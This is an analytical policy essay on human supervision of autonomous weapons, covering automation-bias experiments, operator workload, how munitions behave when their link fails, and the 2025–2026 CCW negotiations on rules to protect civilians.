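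Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how procurement officials and contractors developed the software. Hawley also traces the crews' mistakes to design decisions made years earlier, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But if the main fault was in development, training supervisors to be more sceptical would help less than involving them while engineers can still change the system.

Supervisors can also make mistakes by doubting a system that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with AEGIS, a similar system that the US Navy operates with more emphasis on human judgement. In 1988 the AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

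Such errors still happen. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### When do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

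People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most, so a little knowledge of AI may make people especially willing to defer to it. People also switched more often when the task was harder. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

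*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured responses to good and bad advice separately. It used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

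Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem if supervisors ignored correct warnings that often. The figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who therefore had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516, so it can hardly have left out the trials in which the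 cadet and the AI agreed.

The experiment did not test the error that matters most here, which is failing to act when the machine gives no warning. An autonomous weapon strikes without approval unless the supervisor stops it.

Suppose the weapon's software warns the supervisor about 80% of the civilians who come near a target. If she looks closely only after a warning, she can save at most that 80%. If she also watches when there is no warning and notices half of the civilians the software misses, the maximum rises to 90%.

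A more accurate detector may make it harder for a supervisor to intervene in time, because the supervisor has less reason to keep checking software that has been consistently right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### How many weapons can one person watch?

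Armed forces would like one operator to supervise many weapons. The Tomahawk cruise missile is an early example. Operators could not redirect older versions after launch, but they can send the newer Tactical Tomahawk to a different target in flight. Cummings, who studied how message traffic distracts such operators, considers this a major change in their job.

In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to urgent targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. Performance dropped markedly once operators were busy about 70% of the time. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

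This doesn't mean that one person can watch 12 munitions for approaching civilians, because the operators were reassigning highly autonomous missiles, not searching 12 video feeds for a child.

Stopping strikes also allows less delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control must include the time drones spend waiting for the operator. If each munition needs 20 seconds of attention once every four minutes on average, eight munitions keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time, just below the 70% threshold. But when one of them needs her, she is already busy with one of the other seven about 58% of the time.

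A 20-second wait for the supervisor's attention makes little difference when a cruise missile has an hour left to fly, but a munition in its final dive will explode before she looks. To be free at least 90% of the times she has to check a munition, she can supervise only two at once.

The estimate is still optimistic, because it assumes that the munitions need her attention at unrelated times. Twenty munitions that attack a convoy together all need it at once. The ICRC adds that users may be able to predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities. The supervisor's only practical option may be to stop the whole swarm. She may then hesitate when she thinks one munition is about to hit a civilian, because stopping it would also mean giving up the other 19 strikes.

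Boredom also makes human supervision less dependable. In a long simulation, operators who had little to do while supervising unmanned vehicles became less attentive as the mission went on. Some still performed well, and the best coped by concentrating intensely or switching between activities.

### What a supervisor can add

Despite these problems, armed forces have good reason to keep people watching, as they have long done with automatic defences on ships and armoured vehicles. A supervisor can use information that the weapon's sensors cannot detect. She may know that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, that an aid convoy is late or that a friendly aircraft has a faulty transponder. The Tornado inquiry thought that broader information of this kind would have helped the Patriot crew.

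The most useful intervention often comes before any strike. A ship's defensive gun may fire too quickly for anyone to stop it, but its crew can switch off automatic fire when they know an airliner will pass nearby. The officer in the truck case could likewise pause her munition when she heard that a village was being evacuated, long before the first family reached the square.

A supervisor who can only delay a strike is still useful if someone uses the delay to find out more. An officer hunting trucks can usually wait for more information, but a Patriot crew defending itself against a real missile could not wait long.

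### When the link fails

In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a munition receives a signal 100 times as strong from a jammer one kilometre away as from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can reduce the jammer's advantage.

Hills and buildings can also block the signal. A munition that dives towards a road may drop behind trees or houses, and the link can then fail in the last seconds, when the supervisor most needs it.

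Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver. A jammer near the munition can therefore block the officer's commands while the video still reaches her, because her receiver is far away. She could watch a child walk up to the truck and be unable to stop the strike.

Designers have to decide in advance what the munition does when it loses contact:

| Default | Danger to civilians | Cost to the attacker |
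|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon can strike without supervision until its time runs out | Little immediate cost |
| Hold | No strike while it circles, but it needs another rule for when its battery runs low | Lost time, and a greater chance that the enemy shoots it down |
| Return | Low, if it can still navigate and its route and landing site are safe | A lost strike, and perhaps a revealed launch site |
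| Self-neutralise | No deliberate strike, but falling wreckage and possibly an unexploded warhead | A lost munition, which the enemy may recover |

Suppose the officer's munition loses its link at 14:20 and continues until its time limit at 15:00. At the earlier rate of 0.2 civilian six-wheelers an hour, there is about a 12% chance that at least one more drives into the square during those 40 minutes, and she cannot respond if one does. If the munition instead circles for five minutes and then flies to a crash site she chose beforehand, it cannot strike any of these trucks while out of contact.

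Under the safer default, munitions abort whenever they lose the link. If jamming cuts the link on half of all missions, an army using this default could lose up to half its strikes. Commanders will be tempted to choose "continue" instead, which would remove supervision wherever the enemy jams most heavily.

The best default also depends on the weapon, since a bomb cannot circle and a ship's gun cannot safely stop firing whenever a cable fails. For a munition that searches for trucks, holding briefly and then going to a safe site seems the best compromise.

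### Ukraine and the last stretch of flight

Jamming is widespread in the war in Ukraine, and both sides use drones that can complete an attack after losing their link to the pilot. Typically, the pilot picks a vehicle on the screen and the software locks on to it. If the link then fails, the software keeps tracking the vehicle and steers the drone into it.

This is a "continue" default, but it is much narrower than the one in the officer's munition. A person chose that particular vehicle, so the ICRC would not count the drone as an autonomous weapon for this reason alone. By contrast, a drone that loses its link and then searches for any vehicle matching a target profile selects its own target. News reports may call both drones autonomous, but the two expose civilians to very different risks.

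If the drone loses contact 500 metres from the vehicle and flies at 25 metres per second, the pilot has no control for the last 20 seconds. The danger is similar to that of an artillery shell in flight. The officer's munition, by contrast, could spend 40 minutes out of contact while searching for any six-wheeled truck.

As the software improves, drones can lock on from farther away and fly longer on their own. A drone that locks on from five kilometres away flies alone for 200 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to stop beside the target. The software may also lose the target vehicle behind some trees and lock on to a similar one that comes out the other side, so that the drone attacks a vehicle nobody chose. Designers could prevent this by making the drone abandon the attack if it loses sight of the target for more than a moment, but it would then also abandon some attacks where the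 vehicle that reappeared was the right one.

Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can keep a clear picture and full control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Even with a working link, a pilot concentrating on a vehicle can overlook someone walking towards it.

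## What rules have been proposed, and where do they stand?

No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class, although mines have their own treaties. States have discussed broader rules in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal expert group. The group adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a single state can delay the others. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the group until 2028 to continue drafting and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

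### Four kinds of rule

A rule can protect people who arrive after activation in four main ways. It can confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, limit how long and over what area they are active, require a human to watch them and be able to deactivate them, or require the weapon itself to sense civilians and suspend its attack. In the truck case, the results would have been roughly these:

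| Rule | Woman and children at the well | Farmer who gets his truck back | Displaced family in their own truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only where civilians are absent | Safe if somebody keeps people out of the square | Safe only if he cannot come to collect the truck | Safe if the barrier holds |
| Limits on time and area | Safe if the weapon is already off | Safe if the weapon is already off | Safe if the weapon is already off |
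| Supervision and deactivation | Doubtful in the last seconds | Safe if a scout's report arrives in time | Safe if somebody reports the truck in time |
| Duty to sense civilians and suspend | Safe if the sensors find them | No help, since the truck looks the same | No help, since the truck looks like a target |

A 15-minute time limit would have saved almost everyone in this story, but only because they happened to arrive after it would have expired. On another afternoon, the family might drive in at 14:05. A shorter limit makes it less likely that people will arrive while the weapon is active, but it does much less to protect people standing near a lawful target.

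Combining the rules works better if they fail for different reasons. If a 15-minute limit leaves a 5% chance of a civilian truck arriving, and a supervisor learns of half of those trucks in time, the chance of one arriving unnoticed falls to 2.5%. Adding a requirement to detect civilians would not lower it further, because a sensor cannot distinguish the family's truck from an army truck. The sensor could, however, be the most useful protection for the woman at the well.

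### Fences around minefields

Existing law on mines offers a model for keeping civilians out. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 mine treaty under the CCW, has a rule for anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand and that do not reliably destroy or deactivate themselves. An army may use these mines only in an area that has a marked perimeter, is monitored by soldiers, and is protected by a fence or other barrier, to ensure the "effective exclusion of civilians". The army must also clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility for them. It is excused from these duties only if it has lost control of the area through enemy action.

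The treaty requires soldiers as well as a fence. A fence alone gives little protection if the weapon stays active for long. Suppose two groups of civilians an hour would enter an open area, and a fence stops 95% of them, leaving 0.1 groups an hour. The chance that someone gets in is about 10% in one hour but 91% in a day. Guards can warn people and repair the fence if someone cuts it.

An autonomous gun behind such a fence could be safer than a minefield, because guards who notice a child climbing through could switch off the gun, which they cannot do with simple pressure mines.

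The model is much less useful for an army on the attack, because it works only on ground that the army controls. The officer's square has a perimeter of 20 kilometres, so posting a sentry every 250 metres would take 80 soldiers at any one time, all in territory where the enemy is moving ammunition. If she had 80 soldiers there, she would have little need for the munition. Barriers therefore suit weapons that guard a base, a border or a ship, while the newer weapons that worry the ICRC search for targets in places their users do not control.

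Amended Protocol II also lets armies lay anti-personnel mines outside a fenced area if the mines stop working in time. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. These limits prevent a minefield from killing people for decades, but they do not protect civilians who enter during the first 30 days, when every mine may still be live. On a path that two groups of civilians use every hour, 1,440 groups would pass in that time. Later drafts that rely on similar time limits could leave civilians exposed in the same way.

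China, Russia and the United States are parties to Amended Protocol II, so they have already accepted that mines, one kind of weapon that strikes whatever triggers it, needed detailed rules on barriers, monitoring and self-destruction beyond the general law of war.

### What the ICRC wants

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty with two bans and a set of restrictions. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, states would have to limit:

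- the types of target, to military objectives by nature such as tanks;
- the duration, the area and the scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The ICRC would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Its proposals therefore include versions of three of the four kinds of rule in the table, omitting only a separate duty for the weapon to sense civilians.

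In its summary of an August 2026 working paper, written before the GGE's final session, the ICRC (2026) describes the group's draft report as a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027 and asks states to keep everything in it. The paper also recommends adding two of these points, the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate justified the restriction by saying that when a target is military only because of its use, purpose or location, there is a much higher risk that the object the weapon eventually strikes will be civilian by then. The farmer's truck is an example of this. The restriction was in an earlier version of the group's text, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

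For trucks, buses and houses, limiting the target profile seems to me the most dependable protection on offer.

The rule works without a radio link, a good camera or an alert supervisor, but it has a military disadvantage. Where armies move supplies and soldiers in civilian vehicles, as both sides do in Ukraine, attackers could not send autonomous weapons to look for those vehicles, though they could still attack them with weapons that a person aims. This will be a greater disadvantage for a state that expects jamming to cut its radio links.

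### The draft of December 2025

The GGE's mandate was to formulate elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the outcome is a treaty or a political document. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a rolling text that he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 has five parts, or boxes. Box III begins with prohibitions, including one on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Paragraph 7 of that box is the part most relevant to late arrivals. In it, states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through a non-exhaustive list of measures:

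- **A.** A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- **B.** Effects that users can anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **C.** No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention.
- **D.** Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
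- **E.** A "defined perimeter" and a restriction to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

The officer in the truck case could have satisfied nearly all of these measures and still killed the family. She was part of a chain of command and made a legal assessment. Her munition had a one-hour limit, a fixed area and a single warhead, and it could not change its own instructions. It had no radio link, but measure D is worded with an "or", so she could rely instead on a timer that destroyed the munition at 15:00. Her five-kilometre square was a defined perimeter under measure E, which does not require a fence or keeping civilians out.

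She would most likely have broken the restriction to military objects, because the target profile matched civilian trucks as well as the army trucks she meant to attack. She might also have broken the general rules in the same box, which require distinction, proportionality and precautions in every attack. Whether she did depends largely on whether she should have expected civilian trucks on that road, which is already the test under existing law.

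Replacing "and/or" with "and" would change more than any other small edit to paragraph 7. The officer would have needed a munition she could deactivate, with a timer as a backup in case the link failed. The mine treaty is a precedent, since its technical standard requires both self-destruction and a backup. The requirement would be a problem for weapons that fly far beyond radio range or keep radio silence to avoid detection.

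The December text does not expressly require that a weapon sense civilians, that it suspend its attack when its sensors find them, or that anyone watch it. Box IV comes closest to a rule on sensing. Under it, states should test weapons in realistic simulations and make sure that commanders and operators understand the weapons' limitations. A state that did this honestly would learn how often its sensors miss people, but the text sets no missed-detection rate above which a weapon may not be used.

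I see some respectable reasons for leaving out a duty to sense. Most weapons used against radars and incoming missiles cannot detect civilians, and many states would not give them up. If the duty set no minimum detection rate, a bad sensor would easily satisfy it, and commanders might then trust that sensor too much. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only weapons that attack ground targets in places civilians may enter, require states to publish test results, and bar them from relying on the sensor when they decide whether a mission is lawful.

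### What states agreed in September 2026

The chair issued another rolling text on 5 June 2026, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists two further drafts, dated 7 July and 3 September. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of its last session. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the delegates had stopped the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The adopted elements replace the rolling texts as the current version.

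The definition changed late. The December and June texts both referred to weapons and "functionally integrated" technological components, but the adopted report refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In den Bosch said that the new wording meant the same thing and that delegations were less likely to interpret it in different ways. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find a target can change from one strike to the next, and under the new wording a device may count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute. A surveillance drone that happened to film the displaced family might then need a legal review together with the munition. That could help civilians, because reviewers would have to ask what the whole network can detect and whether the information reaches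 anyone who can stop the strike.

Other changes took something away. The chair's explanations on 3 September, in another United Nations transcript, and the Human Rights Watch account together give this picture:

| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |
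| States should not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Prohibitions and measures apply to design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |

The narrower legal scope matters little for civilians who arrive after activation, because IHL already includes the duties to take precautions and to stop an unlawful attack. Removing design and development seems more serious to me. Designers decide whether a munition has a radio link, a camera or a safe way to abort years before an officer activates it. If an army bought only munitions without links, its officers can do very little when civilians enter the area. States must still review the legality of new weapons, and a strict reviewer could reject such a munition, but the elements no longer direct designers to the problem.

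Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of those words appears in the December text, so they must have entered a later draft. Armenia still welcomed the safeguards on reliability on 3 September, which suggests that at least the reference to reliability was removed in the last day and a half.

The list of measures survived in some form. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that In den Bosch, presenting the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, described its core as a requirement of control and human judgement, together with "relevant measures". Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a duty to sense civilians.

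The measures debated in the final week might require little. The December text had listed the number of engagements among the things to limit, but the draft that delegates debated left it out, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for its return. This is arguably the most important limit for bystanders, because each further strike adds to the danger. The ICRC also pointed out that two of the measures in the draft required only that users *can* do the things listed, not that they do them. A weapon with an adjustable timer would meet such a requirement even if its user set the timer to the maximum.

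The draft still treated deactivation and neutralisation as alternatives. Human Rights Watch listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the points it wanted states to keep.

### Does control mean watching all the time?

Several governments feared that the words "human control" would commit them to constant supervision. Singapore objected to a proposal that humans should be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate cited air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Israel preferred "control and human judgement" because "human control" could suggest continuous control over a running weapon. In its view, humans can also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

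According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of use. The delegate added that these references set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and that the elements as a whole create no new obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also wanted each "must" in the text to bind a state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

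Singapore is right about the last few seconds before an interception, but its example does not show that supervision is pointless in air defence. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the users of existing defensive systems are typically close to the weapon, so they can notice changes around them and adapt or deactivate it. The disputed phrase could have meant no more than that. The officer's munition spent fifty minutes over a road, which gives a human far more time to intervene than an incoming missile does.

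The ICRC does not ask for constant direct control either. Its delegate told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Up to this point, the positions of Israel and the ICRC are fairly close, since both accept that people can exercise much of their control in advance by limiting what the weapon may do.

Responses to the draft differ on whether its measures are compulsory. The ICRC considered them already a minimum. It said that they set no maximum area or time, that they reflect what armed forces do with existing weapons, and that all of them are necessary even though the details vary. Canada saw them as measures that depend on the context, not as existing obligations or as a set that must all be applied together. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential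 safeguards optional. Under Canada's reading, an army could set a time limit without providing any means of deactivation, or the reverse, and still comply with the text.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia went further than Türkiye, saying at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September that international law, including IHL, already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm.

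The United States has long held a similar position in Geneva, arguing that IHL already provides a framework for these weapons and that new prohibitions could stop armed forces from developing more precise ones. During the final session, it proposed narrower wording on the applicable law, with support from the United Kingdom and Canada. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions.

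This position has some merit. The duty to stop an unlawful attack already exists, and it covers situations that people drafting a treaty in 2026 won't foresee. A fixed time limit of 30 minutes, for example, would be too long in a market town and needlessly short on the open sea. A treaty might also leave civilians no better off if only careful armies obey it.

States disagree about what existing law requires after a weapon is activated, which makes the claim that existing law suffices less convincing. They disagree on when an attack begins, whether one target profile can cover a whole class of vehicles, and when an army must prefer a weapon it can recall. UNODA listed morning workshops for the GGE's final week on how IHL applies to hypothetical scenarios. Russia proposes leaving the form of control to each state, which would allow one army to require a live video feed and another to count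 a timer as control, with both claiming to follow the same law.

The history of mines also counts against the argument. Distinction and proportionality already applied to mines, but states still found it necessary to write rules on fences, monitoring, self-destruction and clearance. They wrote those rules after mines had injured a great many civilians, and it would be better to have rules for autonomous weapons earlier.

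### The American directive

The United States limits its own autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The first edition required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. The January 2023 edition also required them to stay within a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

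This rule limits the time and area of an attack and provides for stopping it if those limits are exceeded. It would help if the officer's munition drifted out of the square or was still searching at 15:01, but it would not have helped the family, whom the munition struck inside the square and within the hour. The added words about other constraints could offer more protection. A commander might decide, for instance, that the munition may attack only while there is no civilian traffic on the road. The munition would then need to detect the traffic, or somebody would have to send it that information. The directive leaves the decision to set such a constraint to the commander and does not list approaching civilians as a reason to stop.

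The directive also prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected if communications fail. This keeps a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when it loses its link, but it does not restrict weapons that were permitted to choose their own targets from the start.

These requirements govern how a weapon is built, so they apply before a commander makes any decision about using it. The international text lost its references to design in September, though Human Rights Watch does not attribute that cut to the United States in particular. The directive's weakness is that it is internal policy, which applies only to American forces and which the department that issued it can rewrite on its own. That may be one reason the department finds such a rule easier to accept than a treaty.

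### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Most of the argument was about the second recommendation. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve anything, and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

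Support for negotiations had been growing for a year. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a small majority of its 128 parties.

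In October a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

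The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By the midpoint, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) adds that the expert group will keep working on the text until 2028, and that whether the text should have legal force will depend on the group's recommendations.

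The group therefore kept Schialer's end date but not his draft protocol. Its recommendation will presumably need consensus again, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028. They may accept one more readily if it is as general as the September elements. Such a text would do little for civilians who arrive late, like the family in the truck, because it would set limits without numbers, offer a choice between deactivation and a timer, and include a perimeter that doesn't keep people out.

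States that want stricter rules could negotiate them in another forum. States dissatisfied with Amended Protocol II did this in the 1990s and produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines in about a year, without China, Russia or the United States. Russia already calls discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without the largest military powers would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale, but it could affect which weapons those powers' allies buy and allow on their own territory.

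A narrower treaty is also possible. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog two weeks after the conference, argued for returning to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This would prohibit the weapons for which surrender and injury are hardest to handle, but not a munition that targets trucks, even if civilians are inside.
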